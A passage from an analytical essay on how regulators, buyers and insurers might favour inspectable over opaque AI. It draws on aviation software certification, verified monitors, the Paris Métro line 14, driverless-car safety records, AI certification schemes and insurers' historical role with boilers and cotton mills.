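At level A, tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. A decision with ten yes-or-no conditions has 1,024 possible combinations, but as few as 11 well-chosen tests can satisfy the rule. Engineers also have to trace the code back to requirements, so that all the software on the aircraft has a known purpose.

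Regulators ask for this evidence because test flights could never provide enough. For a large airliner, a catastrophic failure should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. If failures occur at random at a rate *r*, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−*rT*), which falls to 5% when *r* × *T* is about 3. Being 95% confident of meeting the target would therefore take about 3 billion flight hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft.

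A supplement called DO-333 lets manufacturers replace some testing and review with mathematical proof. The proof method must be sound, meaning it never reports that a property holds when it doesn't, and the manufacturer must justify any assumptions. Some tests on the real hardware are still necessary. Airbus had already used proof in place of some unit tests on the A380, under an earlier version of the standard.

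The supplement is a useful precedent for verifiable AI because it lowers the net cost of proof by letting a manufacturer skip other work. But it doesn't require proof, so a company that finds testing cheaper can keep testing.

Software can meet its requirements and still crash an aircraft if the requirements are dangerous. The Boeing 737 MAX had a flight-control function that, as specified, relied on a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down when that sensor gave false readings. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

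### Why a trained network fits badly

A neural network's behaviour comes from its training data, so nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement. Rules that require tests to run every line of code don't help either, because the code that runs a network is mostly a short loop of multiplications and additions. A handful of tests can run every line while exploring almost none of what the network can do.

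The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is trying to replace the missing evidence. In its 2024 guidance, it asks developers to justify their choice of data, document the training and show that the network works on inputs not used in its training. The guidance covers systems that assist people or work alongside them and that finish training before they enter service. In November 2025 the agency began consulting on more detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. The American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), published a roadmap in 2024 that also distinguishes systems that stop learning before use from those that keep learning. It recommends gaining experience with lower-risk uses first.

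Both agencies are therefore changing the evidence they require to accommodate opaque designs, at least for limited uses. This is a concession to the competitiveness argument, but neither agency has offered an easy route to approval for a network that could cause a catastrophe by itself.

People can prove things about a neural network even if they can't read it. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises a strong or weak turn to the left or right, or no turn. Its designers calculated the best advice for a vast number of situations in advance and stored it in tables. The tables took up about 2 gigabytes, a lot for an aircraft's computer, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate them, which together take up only a few megabytes.

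In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, tested these networks with a program called Reluplex. Each network has 300 internal units, each either on or off for a given input, so there are 2^300 possible patterns. Reluplex avoids checking most of them by deciding whether a unit is on or off only when the proof depends on it. It proved, for example, that the networks it checked never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within a specified range of distances and speeds. It also found inputs that violated some other desirable properties, and some checks ran out of time.

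Such counterexamples are useful because ordinary testing might never have found them. But this was an exceptionally favourable case, because each network takes only five numbers as input and the original tables define the right answer for every situation. In 2021, engineers at Airbus and elsewhere proposed a hybrid that would use a network where a checker had confirmed its advice and the tables everywhere else.

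### Simple monitors that can overrule complex software

Engineers can also use a learned controller without verifying it, by putting a simpler, verified system in charge of it. The learned controller flies the aircraft in normal conditions. If the aircraft is about to enter a state from which a basic backup controller could not recover, a monitor hands control to the backup.

Take a drone that must not cross a boundary. If it flies towards the boundary at speed *v*, takes time *t* to react and can brake at a rate *b*, it needs a distance of

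*v* × *t* + *v*²/(2*b*)

to stop. At 20 metres per second, with a half-second reaction and braking of 5 metres per second squared, that comes to 50 metres. At half the speed it is 15 metres. The monitor needs only the drone's position and speed, so engineers can prove that it always acts in time, whatever the learned controller does. The proof assumes that the position and speed are accurate and that the brakes work.

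ASTM F3269, an industry standard for unmanned aircraft, describes how to use this arrangement. American F-16 fighters have carried a related system since 2014, in which the unpredictable component is the pilot. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot does not react, the system automatically pulls the aircraft up. The US Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots.

The competitiveness argument does not fit this arrangement well, because the learned controller can benefit from every new chip while the safety claim rests on a monitor that stays the same. Like Holtman's advertising system, the arrangement falls between a changed architecture and an added safeguard. One drawback is that the drone has to slow down near the boundary. Another is that the monitor works only if someone can define the danger in terms that a simple program can measure. That is easy for a line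 on a map but much harder for a child stepping out from behind a parked van, because the monitor would need a learned vision system to recognise the child.

### Paris Métro line 14

Trains run on fixed tracks, which makes their dangers much easier to define. When line 14 of the Paris Métro opened in October 1998, it ran without drivers, so no one on board could correct a software error. Matra Transport wrote the line's safety-critical software with the B method, which the computer scientist Jean-Raymond Abrial created.

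Engineers using B begin with a mathematical statement of what the software must do, such as never allowing two trains onto the same section of track. They rewrite it in stages, adding detail until it is close to ordinary code. At every stage they must prove that the new version satisfies the previous one. A program then translates the final version into a conventional programming language.

Abrial later gave figures for line 14 and for an automatic shuttle at Charles de Gaulle airport.

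| | Line 14 | Airport shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of B | 115,000 | 183,000 |
| Lines of final code (Ada) | 86,000 | 158,000 |
| Proofs | 27,800 | 43,610 |
| Proofs that needed human help | 8.1% | 3.3% |
| Human effort on those proofs | 7.1 person-months | 4.6 person-months |

People therefore had to help with about 2,250 proofs for line 14, or roughly 15 per working day. The shuttle's software was almost twice as long but needed less human effort, which suggests that the tools or the engineers had improved with experience, as they would need to for safer designs.

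The effort was far smaller than the 12 person-years it took to prove the 8,500 lines of seL4, but the figures aren't directly comparable. Abrial's figures leave out the time engineers spent writing the B versions, which they designed for proof from the start. seL4 is also a much more intricate program, because it is an operating-system kernel.

Engineers at ClearSy, a French company that develops tools for B, reported in 2007 that nobody had found a bug in line 14's proved software since the proofs were finished, either in testing or in nearly nine years of service. ClearSy has a commercial interest in the method's reputation, but a serious failure on a busy public metro would have been hard to hide. The record does not show that proof alone made the line safe, because the developers also protected against hardware faults and the platforms have screen doors.

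European railway standards strongly recommend formal methods for the most critical software but do not require them. RATP, the public operator of line 14 of the Paris metro, wanted them and needed unusual confidence in the software because the trains would have no drivers. Proving the software was a small part of the cost of building the line, and no competitor could undercut RATP by running trains on the same track with unproved software.

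### Driverless cars

Driverless cars combine the problems of the other industries. A few dangers, such as driving too close to the car in front, are easy to define, but the software also has to recognise cyclists, police officers' gestures and mattresses that have fallen off lorries. Engineers disagree about how much structure to impose on the software. In a modular system, separate parts detect objects, predict their movements and plan a path, so people can inspect what passes between the parts. An end-to-end system learns to turn camera images directly into driving decisions.

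Tesla has gone furthest towards end-to-end learning. Version 12 of its driver-assistance software, which reached customers in early 2024, replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code with neural networks, according to the company. It relies on cameras, and Tesla trains it on driving data from its customers' cars. This is very close to the approach Sutton argues for in his essay.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, uses cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. In December 2025 the company said its software uses a large learned model that it can train from end to end, though people often describe the software as modular. The model still produces explicit descriptions of objects and roads, which a separate onboard check can use to validate the planned path. Most of the intelligence is therefore in opaque networks, and the remaining structure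 is there partly so that the networks can be checked.

Mobileye, an Israeli supplier to carmakers, has published the most explicit safety rules. Its researchers proposed a formula in 2017 for how far a car must stay behind the one in front:

*d* = *vt* + ½*at*² + (*v* + *at*)²/(2*b*) − *w*²/(2*B*).

Here *v* is the speed of the rear car and *w* the speed of the front one. The formula covers the worst case, in which the front car brakes as hard as it can, at rate *B*, while the rear car accelerates at rate *a* for its whole reaction time *t* before braking at rate *b*. Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, the reaction time is half a second, and *a*, *b* and *B* are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared. The rear car must then stay about 40 metres behind. If the designers assume that the rear car will brake at 6 instead of 4, the required gap falls to 22 metres.

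A car that follows the formula will not run into the car ahead, provided these assumptions hold and its sensors are accurate. But somebody has to choose *b* and balance safety against progress, since other drivers will constantly cut in front of a car that leaves 40 metres in heavy traffic. The formula also does not protect a pedestrian whom the cameras have missed.

Mobileye gives its driverless cars two perception systems, one using cameras and the other using radar and lidar, to reduce the risk of missing a pedestrian. If each has a serious failure in one hour out of 10,000, and we make the optimistic assumption that the failures are independent, both fail together in one hour out of 100 million. If just 1% of failures have a cause that affects both systems, such as heavy snow, they fail together about once in a million hours, or 100 times as often. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and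 Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers separately write the same program and found that the versions failed on the same inputs much more often than independence would predict.

| | Waymo | Mobileye | Tesla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving software | Large learned models with explicit outputs that on-board checks can use | Learned perception, with explicit rules that limit the planned path | Largely end-to-end neural networks |
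| Main public safety evidence | Crash rates without a driver | Published rules and an argument from redundancy | Crash rates, mostly with a supervising driver |
| Who seeks permission to operate | Waymo | Usually the carmaker or fleet operator | Tesla |
| Who is likely to answer for a crash | Waymo, as fleet operator | The carmaker or operator, depending on the contract | The driver of a supervised car, or Tesla for its own robotaxis |

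### What the crash records show

Waymo has the strongest public evidence. In a 2025 study of 56.7 million driverless miles, Waymo's own researchers reported 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same places, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The first figure is imprecise because serious crashes are so rare, and its uncertainty range is 39% to 99%. Outsiders can check much of the work because the researchers published their methods and American companies have to report driverless crashes to the federal government.

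Even this distance was too short to show much about deaths. About 1.09 people die for every 100 million miles that Americans drive. Using the same calculation as for aircraft, researchers at RAND, an American research institute, pointed out in 2016 that a driverless fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it does no worse. Large fleets can cover that distance within a few years, so accident rates are a practical test for cars, as they never could be for airliners. But companies keep changing the software, and strictly speaking, miles driven by an old version are evidence only about that version.

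A low crash rate can also hide a specific fault. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after its cars had illegally passed school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. The rule is clear and short, so an explicit check on the planned path should be able to enforce it once the car has recognised the bus and its signals.

Tesla's figures are much harder to interpret. The company compares crashes involving its driver-assistance system with national averages, but a person is supposed to supervise the system, so the results measure the software and the driver together. Tesla's cars are also newer than average and drive on a different mix of roads. In October 2025 the federal road-safety agency opened an investigation covering about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that cars using the system had run red lights and broken other traffic laws.

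In June 2025 Tesla launched a small robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, with an employee in each car, and in January 2026 it began offering some rides without one. Waymo had been carrying passengers in cars with no one at the wheel since 2020. Waymo's lead is only limited evidence for structure and redundancy, because Waymo also started years earlier, uses more sensors, maps its cities in detail and has remote staff who help when the software has trouble. Tesla catching up with cheaper cars would be much stronger evidence for the bitter lesson than Waymo's lead is against it.

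### Approval and liability on the road

American federal law largely leaves the choice of design to manufacturers. They certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, and the government investigates and seeks recalls afterwards. States decide who may operate vehicles without a driver. California requires a series of permits, and Texas, which had been more permissive, passed a law in 2025 requiring commercial driverless operators to get state authorisation. Neither state requires a modular design. European regulators want more evidence before approval, including a documented argument that the system is safe, but they also leave the architecture to the manufacturer.

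Liability differs more between the companies than approval does. Waymo runs its own fleet and Alphabet can pay almost any judgment, so Waymo should expect to bear most of the cost of crashes its software causes, which puts its *s* in the choice condition close to 1. Tesla maintains that customers remain responsible when they drive with its supervised system. Courts don't always agree, but Tesla can expect to pay a smaller share. Its incentives change when it removes the driver, which may help explain why it has taken much longer to do that than it promised.

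Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 would settle in advance who is responsible for how a self-driving car drives. Once a car is authorised to drive itself, a company must take responsibility for its behaviour, and the person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for how it drives. The Act requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Any architecture that meets this standard is acceptable, so an opaque system with a good record would be legal.

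### What each duty selects for

A duty to give reasons encourages companies to use whatever produces acceptable reasons at the lowest cost. In lending, that could be a scorecard, a constrained model, or an opaque model with an explanation tool. A stricter duty could favor inspectable designs more, for example by requiring lenders to show that their stated reasons fully determine the decision. Post-hoc explanation tools would usually fail that test.

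Requiring proof, or giving credit for it, favours software that is small, well specified and built with proof in mind. Of these rules, only this one clearly favours a different architecture. So far, though, it has tended to limit the role of neural networks rather than replace them, with a verified monitor taking the safety-critical role.

Judging driverless cars by their accident rates favours those that crash less, whatever their design. This suits opaque systems if more data and computing power make them crash less, and the public benefits too. But this approach works only for harms that are frequent enough to measure and small enough to survive, so it offers little protection against a rare catastrophe.

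Software in all these industries also has an advantage over general-purpose AI because its tasks are narrow. A loan either goes into default or doesn't, and two trains are either on the same section of track or not. Nobody can write an equally precise test for good advice on any subject. A verified monitor could today enforce clear limits on some parts of a general-purpose agent's job, such as how much money it may spend. The monitor could block a payment above the limit, but it could not tell whether a smaller payment was going to a fraudster.

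## Evidence on what buyers will pay for assurance

Hospitals, banks and armies lose money or lives when their software fails, so they have reason to want safer AI regardless of what the law requires. But they can reward a safer design only if they can tell it apart from a riskier one.

### When buyers cannot see quality

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof showed how a market can drive out better products when only the sellers know which products are better. His example was the market for used cars.

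Suppose a safe AI system is worth $10,000 a year to a buyer and costs $8,000 to supply, while an unsafe one is worth $4,000 and costs $3,000. If half the systems on sale are safe and buyers can't tell which, they will pay at most the average value, $7,000. Suppliers of safe systems then lose at least $1,000 on every sale, so they leave the market. They could cover their costs only if at least two thirds of the systems on sale were safe. Once buyers learn that only unsafe systems remain, the price falls to $4,000 or less, and the many buyers who would pay $9,000 for a system they knew was safe can't find one.

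A regulator would repair this market by offering free certificates that reveal quality exactly. *The Market for Lemons and the Regulator's Signalling Problem* (2023) concludes that only the lemons would then go without one. *Credible Persuasion* (2022) proves that a seller can't make a credible disclosure that improves a lemons market if the seller could secretly swap the test for another that produces the same overall mix of results.

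Some information about opaque AI is available but too hard to extract. *Turning Lemons into Peaches using Secure Computation* (2018) gives the example of diesel cars with excess emissions, which buyers and government agencies could have found with a different test. Similarly, a hospital that has every weight of a neural network still can't work out when the network will fail.

To solve Akerlof's problem, a certificate for AI would therefore have to show how often a particular system causes serious harm in a particular use, including in untested situations. Unsafe systems would also have to fail the test. Inspectable designs could make such certificates cheaper and more reliable.

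### A laboratory market with bad AI in it

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, tested how well people choose when some AI systems are lemons. They recruited 330 people online to make 30 decisions each about possible skin cancers, loan applications and suspicious hotel reviews. For each decision, participants could judge the case themselves or hand it to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons 15%. Some participants saw an accuracy score for each system, but a third of the lemons scored as well as the good systems.

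When three of the ten systems were lemons, the scores helped participants get about 1.2 more decisions right out of every ten. With six lemons the gain was 0.8, and with nine it was too small to distinguish from chance. Much of this decline occurred because a third of the lemons received high scores. With six lemons, four good systems and two lemons had high scores, so a high-scoring system was good two times out of three. With nine lemons, it was good only one time in four. A certificate that a third of unsafe systems can obtain is therefore least useful where unsafe systems are most common and buyers most need help.

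In another version, participants could identify the good system with certainty, yet they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions to it. The researchers had expected, based on earlier studies, that people would be right about 55% of the time on their own, so participants would have done better to use the system more. Even a perfect certificate may leave many buyers unwilling to use AI. The experiment kept prices fixed, so it doesn't show whether suppliers of good systems would have left the market.

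### What people say they would pay

Most evidence on willingness to pay comes from conjoint surveys, in which people choose between imaginary products and researchers infer the value of each feature from the choices. *Consumers Are Willing to Pay a Price for Explainable, But Not for Green AI* (König, Wurster and Siewert, 2021) surveyed more than 1,000 people in Germany about personal AI assistants. Respondents valued explainable AI, but the Technical University of Munich reports that minor costs were enough to cancel out this value. Japanese consumers seemed keener on transparency, which they valued more than performance, according to Osaka University's *AI assistants offer challenging choice* (2024).

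*Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021) reports an experiment in which people would pay more for an algorithm's financial advice if it came with an explanation. Short explanations of the algorithm as a whole, or of its performance, had the largest effect. Explanations based on individual factors had a weaker, only marginally significant effect. These results are discouraging for inspectable designs, because a supplier can report an opaque system's performance as easily as an inspectable one's.

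The results of health surveys depend heavily on the question asked. Ploug, Sundby and colleagues asked 1,027 Danish adults to choose between AI systems for hospitals (*Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, 2021). Whether a doctor had final responsibility accounted for 46.8% of the weight in their choices, explanation for 27.3% and performance for only 6.6%.

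However, the Danish survey never offered a system that performed worse than a doctor, and none of the systems had a price, so respondents could ask for explanations without giving up much. By the survey's measure, they valued an explanation less clear than a doctor's only 29% as much as one that was equally clear. But doctors explain their decisions without describing what happened in their neurons, so a convincing post-hoc explanation of an opaque system might satisfy these respondents.

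*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* reports that two British citizens' juries, with 36 members in total, weighed accuracy against explanations differently depending on the AI's use. For diagnosing strokes, 86% chose the most accurate system over more explainable ones, and for matching kidneys to patients, 92% did. For recruitment and criminal justice, most jurors gave explanations at least as much weight as accuracy. The sample was small, but *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* cites a survey in which dermatology patients, unlike the jurors judging medical uses, gave more weight to explainability (26.6%) than to accuracy (20.6%). In that survey, 41.6% said they would not rely on a system whose decisions neither doctor nor patient could trace.

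The jurors' votes as a whole are more promising for inspectable AI than their medical votes alone. People seem most willing to accept less accuracy in exchange for an explanation when they are being judged, as in hiring. Many of those decisions use tabular data, which suits inspectable models.

Survey respondents don't have to spend any money when they say they would buy something, so their answers probably overstate what they would pay. *PRISM-X* (2026) used a better method to measure demand for personalised AI assistants. Participants named the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each assistant, and the researchers then picked one of the assistants at random. Anyone who had bid at least the cost of providing it could buy the subscription at cost. Bids affected whether participants could buy the subscription but not its price, so participants did best by bidding honestly. Researchers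 could use the same method to sell two versions of an assistant, one of them independently certified, and measure how much more buyers will pay for the certified version.

### Doctors and companies as buyers

Professionals who use AI at work often care more about its results than about understanding how it reached them. In *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, an interview study about software that reads heart traces, most clinicians did not particularly want to know how an algorithm reached its decision as long as high accuracy was guaranteed. One wanted to know less, because doctors already have too much to think about. Somebody has to guarantee that accuracy, so the clinicians were in effect asking for assurance.

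Those who do want explanations may want different ones. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* asked clinicians to rate three ways of explaining predictions about who would need hospital treatment. No two clinicians agreed closely on how understandable or useful the explanations were. A supplier of readable medical AI would struggle to satisfy them all with one design.

Companies' purchases support the same conclusion. The Bank of England found that British financial firms bought many AI systems they only partly understood. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI because they feared errors and malfunctions. In another survey, over 90% of respondents wanted insurance designed for frontier AI. Yet business spending on frontier AI grew by over 300% in 2025,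 and three providers' models accounted for more than 80% of deployments. Even allowing for Trout's interest in selling AI insurance, the spending suggests that business leaders have mostly responded to their fears by buying opaque models more cautiously.

### What large buyers write into their rules

Governments and regulated industries buy enough software to demand a different design, but their recent rules mostly require tests, documents and contractual rights. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, assess its effects and keep monitoring it. An agency without access to a model's code can meet the testing requirement by querying the model and studying its answers.

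Since January 2025, European banks have had to secure rights to inspect and audit the technology suppliers they depend on for critical functions. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and an industry coalition published guidance advising hospitals to find out how suppliers validated their AI tools and to monitor the tools in use. Banks and hospitals can do all of this even if the model is opaque.

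Defence and security buyers want assurance because errors can have grave consequences and because they need to check suppliers' claims, according to techUK, a British trade association. But armed forces also want an advantage over their enemies, and in its AI strategy of January 2026 the US defence department treated moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment.

The British government has also considered using its purchasing power to encourage better management. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, describes a plan to build a free self-assessment tool into government procurement. Suppliers would use the tool to check their own organisational practices, so a buyer would learn little from it about how any particular model works.

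### Certificates for companies and certificates for products

The best-known AI certificate is also about management. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets out how an organisation should assign responsibility for AI, assess risks and respond to problems. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) notes that a certificate typically lasts three years, with annual audits. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the certificate does not show that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair.

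CEPA, a policy research centre, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, IBM and the cloud businesses of Amazon and Google all hold the certificate. It may help a buyer avoid a badly run company, but it can't help inspectable designs stand out when the leading suppliers of opaque ones have it too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a certified management system as evidence of due care in a negligence claim, so the certificate may reduce a firm's expected liability without any change to its model, which could make opaque designs more profitable.

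Uptake is hard to measure. BSI, a British certification company, said in April 2026 that only a few organisations had obtained the certificate (BSI, 2026). *LAAF* (2026) calls the evidence on uptake thin because accredited certification began only in 2024–2025.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched the AIUC-1 standard in 2025. The standard comes closer to what Akerlof's buyers need because it covers particular AI agents. Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm that audits against the standard, explains that auditors examine an agent's code, configuration and logs, while AIUC tests it with thousands of hostile prompts. AIUC retests agents at least quarterly. Fieldguide (2026), whose agents help accountants with audits, said its certificate met the demands of customers' security, legal and procurement teams.

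In 2026, UiPath, Fieldguide and BlackLine each announced that they were the first in their part of the software market to earn AIUC-1 certification, BlackLine as recently as November (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). These claims suggest that few companies have the certificate. It may spread faster after AIUC's October partnership with the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

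Schellman (2026), the first authorised auditor, says the testing "validates product guardrails". A company that fails the tests can therefore add better filters and permissions to the same opaque model. AIUC has a conflict of interest, because it wrote the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for the agents. Credit-rating agencies, which earned fees from the companies they rated, gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Unlike them, AIUC has a reason to be strict, because it could lose money if an agent it certified and insured fails.

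*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) proposes combining management certificates with product assessments and recommends that governments favour certified systems when they buy. This would increase demand for assurance, but it would increase demand for inspectable designs only if the product assessment gave credit for them.

### The British market for assurance

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts over 524 companies in Britain's AI assurance market, which added about £1.01bn to the economy in 2024. The government's figure for all British AI companies that year was £11.8bn, and Digital Watch's *Cybersecurity sector revenue reaches £14.7 billion in UK* puts cybersecurity's contribution at £9.1bn. These figures measure the value that suppliers add, which is less than what customers spend.

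Predictions of how much the AI assurance market will grow are unreliable. The UK government first estimated that the market could exceed £6.53bn by 2035, then raised the figure to over £18.8bn in its 2025 roadmap. The government also found that many potential customers don't understand AI's risks, the relevant rules or what assurance could do for them.

The market for assurance also has a lemons problem. The roadmap says that the quality of the goods and services on sale is unclear, and it cites research suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. If customers can't tell careful auditors from careless ones, the careful ones may be unable to charge enough to cover their costs. The government responded by starting to create a profession, with a code of ethics and eventually professional certification. Its plan did not include certifying AI products.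 techUK's *One year on* reports that by September 2026 BCS, the professional body for computing, was chairing the group responsible for this work.

Most of this market is services and tools for checking AI that customers already have or plan to buy. Its size is therefore evidence of demand for safeguards around existing models, but a poor guide to how much anyone would spend on a different kind of model.

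### Whether safety-critical buyers could support their own models

Suppose an ordinary language model for professional use costs $100m to train and stays on sale for two years, and half its revenue is left after running costs. Customers must then spend $100m a year on the model to cover the training cost. The table applies the costs of the readable designs described earlier to this hypothetical model.

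| Design | Training cost compared with an ordinary model | Customer spending needed each year |
|---|---|---|
| Layer of named concepts | Roughly the same | About $100m |
| Readable signals between layers (ParityTransformer) | 8 to 14 times | $0.8bn to $1.4bn |
| Readable circuits (sparse weights) | 100 to 1,000 times | $10bn to $100bn |

Hospitals, banks and armies could plausibly support the concept-layer model, and buyers from many countries acting together might support a ParityTransformer. No group of buyers looks able to support the sparse-weight model. Even so, $100m is a small amount to spend on a language model. Matching a $25bn frontier training run with a ParityTransformer would require customers to spend at least $200bn a year.

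Safety-critical buyers also don't form one market. A hospital wants a model that understands medical records, and an army wants one that works without an internet connection. If each needs its own inspectable system, each must cover much of the development cost alone.

Buyers can also get some protection more cheaply through contracts. ITPro's *What is AI insurance?* describes performance guarantees that refund licence fees if a model misses a target for accuracy or fairness. A guarantee can indicate a model's quality without anyone inspecting it, because it costs the supplier of a worse model more. On a $100,000 licence, a supplier whose model has a 2% chance of missing the target expects to refund $2,000, while one with a 30% chance expects to refund $30,000. But a refund does little for a patient who received the wrong drug, and a target based on average accuracy won't reveal a rare, catastrophic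 fault.

A buyer with a narrow task and a large budget can still get a different design, as RATP did for line 14 of the Paris Métro. A hospital that wants help with any question a doctor might ask can't order a comparable product, so it will probably buy an opaque model and pay for tests, monitoring and a guarantee.

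## Insurers as private regulators, from boilers to AI

A refund when an AI model misses its accuracy target protects a buyer against a small loss. For larger losses businesses buy insurance, and the insurer then loses money when the AI fails. The same incentive led insurers to help change the design of boilers and cotton mills. They have done much less for computer security, and in 2026 many were preparing to stop covering AI.

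### How an insurer can change a design

An insurer's most obvious tool is price. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers nuclear power stations, inspects each site and can add a surcharge to the premium if its engineers rate the plant poorly. Monitoring can also change behaviour. Trout cites an American study in which drivers who let their insurer monitor them became 30% safer. Insurers can require a precaution as a condition of cover, as many cyber insurers do with multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login). They can also do research and lobby for safety rules. American car insurers jointly fund an institute that crash-tests cars, and insurers lobbied for compulsory airbags.

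The bluntest way for an insurer to discourage a risk is to refuse to cover it, but a competitor can undo this by offering coverage. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist offer Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance company in Philadelphia as a model for AI because it rewarded safer building. But the company later stopped insuring houses with trees in front because the trees got in firefighters' way, and in 1784 a rival opened that would insure those houses.

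These tools do little unless the law makes firms pay for harm, because otherwise firms have no liability to insure. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (2025), a set of comments on a state report, makes this point against the idea that insurance alone could make AI companies bear the costs they cause.

### Why the premium has to depend on the design

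Insurance can also make firms less careful because someone else bears the loss, a problem called moral hazard. In the running example, the opaque design earns $10m a year with a 2% chance of causing a $100m harm, and the inspectable design earns $9m with a 0.5% chance. The table shows which design is more profitable under strict liability, for a firm that can pay the full $100m and for one that has only $30m.

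| Insurance | Firm that can pay $100m | Firm with $30m |
|---|---|---|
| None | Inspectable, by $0.5m | Opaque, by $0.55m |
| Full cover, at $1.5m for either design | Opaque, by $1m | Opaque, by $1m |
| Full cover, at 20% more than the expected harm | Inspectable, by $0.8m | Inspectable, by $0.8m |

If the insurer charges the same premium for both designs, the richer firm switches to the opaque one, so insurance is worse than liability alone. If the premium follows the risk, even the firm with $30m chooses the inspectable design. But that firm wouldn't buy such a policy voluntarily, because covering the opaque design would cost it $2.4m a year, and without insurance it expects to pay only $0.6m. Insurance can therefore solve the judgment-proof problem only if it is compulsory and the insurer can tell the designs apart.

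### When loss prevention outweighs moral hazard

Supporters of regulation by insurance think insurers are good at telling risks apart. The Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, which condenses a 2012 article by Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, argues that government regulators usually have no better information than anyone else and aren't paid for performance, while an insurer that misjudges a risk loses money.

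Trout asks when this advantage is large enough to matter. He works for AIUC, the insurer behind the AIUC-1 standard, though he reports that it did not fund the article. His test is whether, compared with liability alone, insurers prevent more harm than moral hazard adds. Insurance can pass only if something already stops firms from taking proper care and insurers have the means and the motive to correct it.

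He finds the most scope in catastrophes that hurt outsiders, since firms already have some commercial reason to protect their own customers. The leading AI developers are also racing for market share, and they have weak incentives to do safety research because it is expensive and rivals can copy the results. A bad accident could damage the whole industry's reputation, but each company would bear only part of that harm.

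Trout doesn't think insurance would do much to help the largest AI developers pay damages that exceed their assets. He estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20bn for one company, and these developers have enormous assets of their own. The benefit would have to come from insurers paying attention to rare disasters while developers concentrate on their next product.

The American law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz are much more sceptical. They argued in 2022 that most of what insurers do about risk offsets the carelessness that insurance itself causes, rather than making customers safer than they would be without insurance. A deductible, for example, restores some caution by leaving the customer to pay the first part of a loss. They also point out that an insurer that pays for safety improvements may not profit from them, because a competitor can offer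 the safer customer a lower premium.

The two sides partly agree. Abraham and Schwarcz accept that specialised insurers can be effective, and Trout accepts that ordinary insurers often aren't. According to Trout, studies of routine pollution sometimes find that insurance increases it, while insurance against large spills and leaking storage tanks seems to reduce harm. One reason is that an insurer can learn about small, frequent losses by paying claims, but the claims from a catastrophe might bankrupt it.

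### Boilers

The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company is the classic example of successful private regulation by an insurer. It opened in Connecticut in 1866, a year after boilers exploded on the steamboat *Sultana* and killed well over a thousand people. Its policies included regular inspections, and the company became known for spending more on inspections than on claims.

The company also influenced how boilers were built. Manufacturers commonly made the shell by overlapping the edges of a curved steel plate and riveting them. The pressure bent the metal slightly at the overlap, and cracks could grow between the two layers, where inspectors couldn't see them. A butt joint, in which the edges meet and separate strips cover them on both sides, kept the shell rounder and avoided this bending. The insurer published boiler specifications in 1889, and in 1914 the American Society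 of Mechanical Engineers completed a national code that required butt joints in most large boilers.

This is close to what supporters of inspectable AI hope for. Inspection had failed to find an important fault, so engineers changed the structure instead of inspecting more often. But the national code came almost half a century after the company was founded. Many boiler owners bought no insurance, and lawmakers acted only after more disasters. An explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people in 1905, and two years later the state set up a board to write boiler rules. The insurer supplied knowledge and inspectors, but a law was needed to reach owners who had never been its customers.

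The better joint was also cheap compared with a boiler explosion and did the same job as the old one, so an insurer could recommend it without asking anyone to give up steam power.

### Cotton mills

The factory mutuals began because an insurer refused to charge less for a safer mill. Zachariah Allen had built his textile mill in Rhode Island to resist fire and asked for a lower premium, but his insurer charged all mills much the same. In 1835 Allen and other mill owners founded a mutual, an insurance company owned by its customers, and admitted only mills that met its standards.

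The mutuals spread a way of building they called slow-burning construction. Ordinary floors rested on many thin joists, and fire travelled quickly through the hollow spaces between them. Slow-burning floors used thick planks on a few heavy beams, which charred on the outside but kept their strength for longer. This was a change of architecture, unlike the automatic sprinklers the mutuals tested and promoted from the 1880s. Both reduced losses, and members shared the savings. The mutuals did so well that in 1890 several ordinary insurers formed an association to compete for the same factories.

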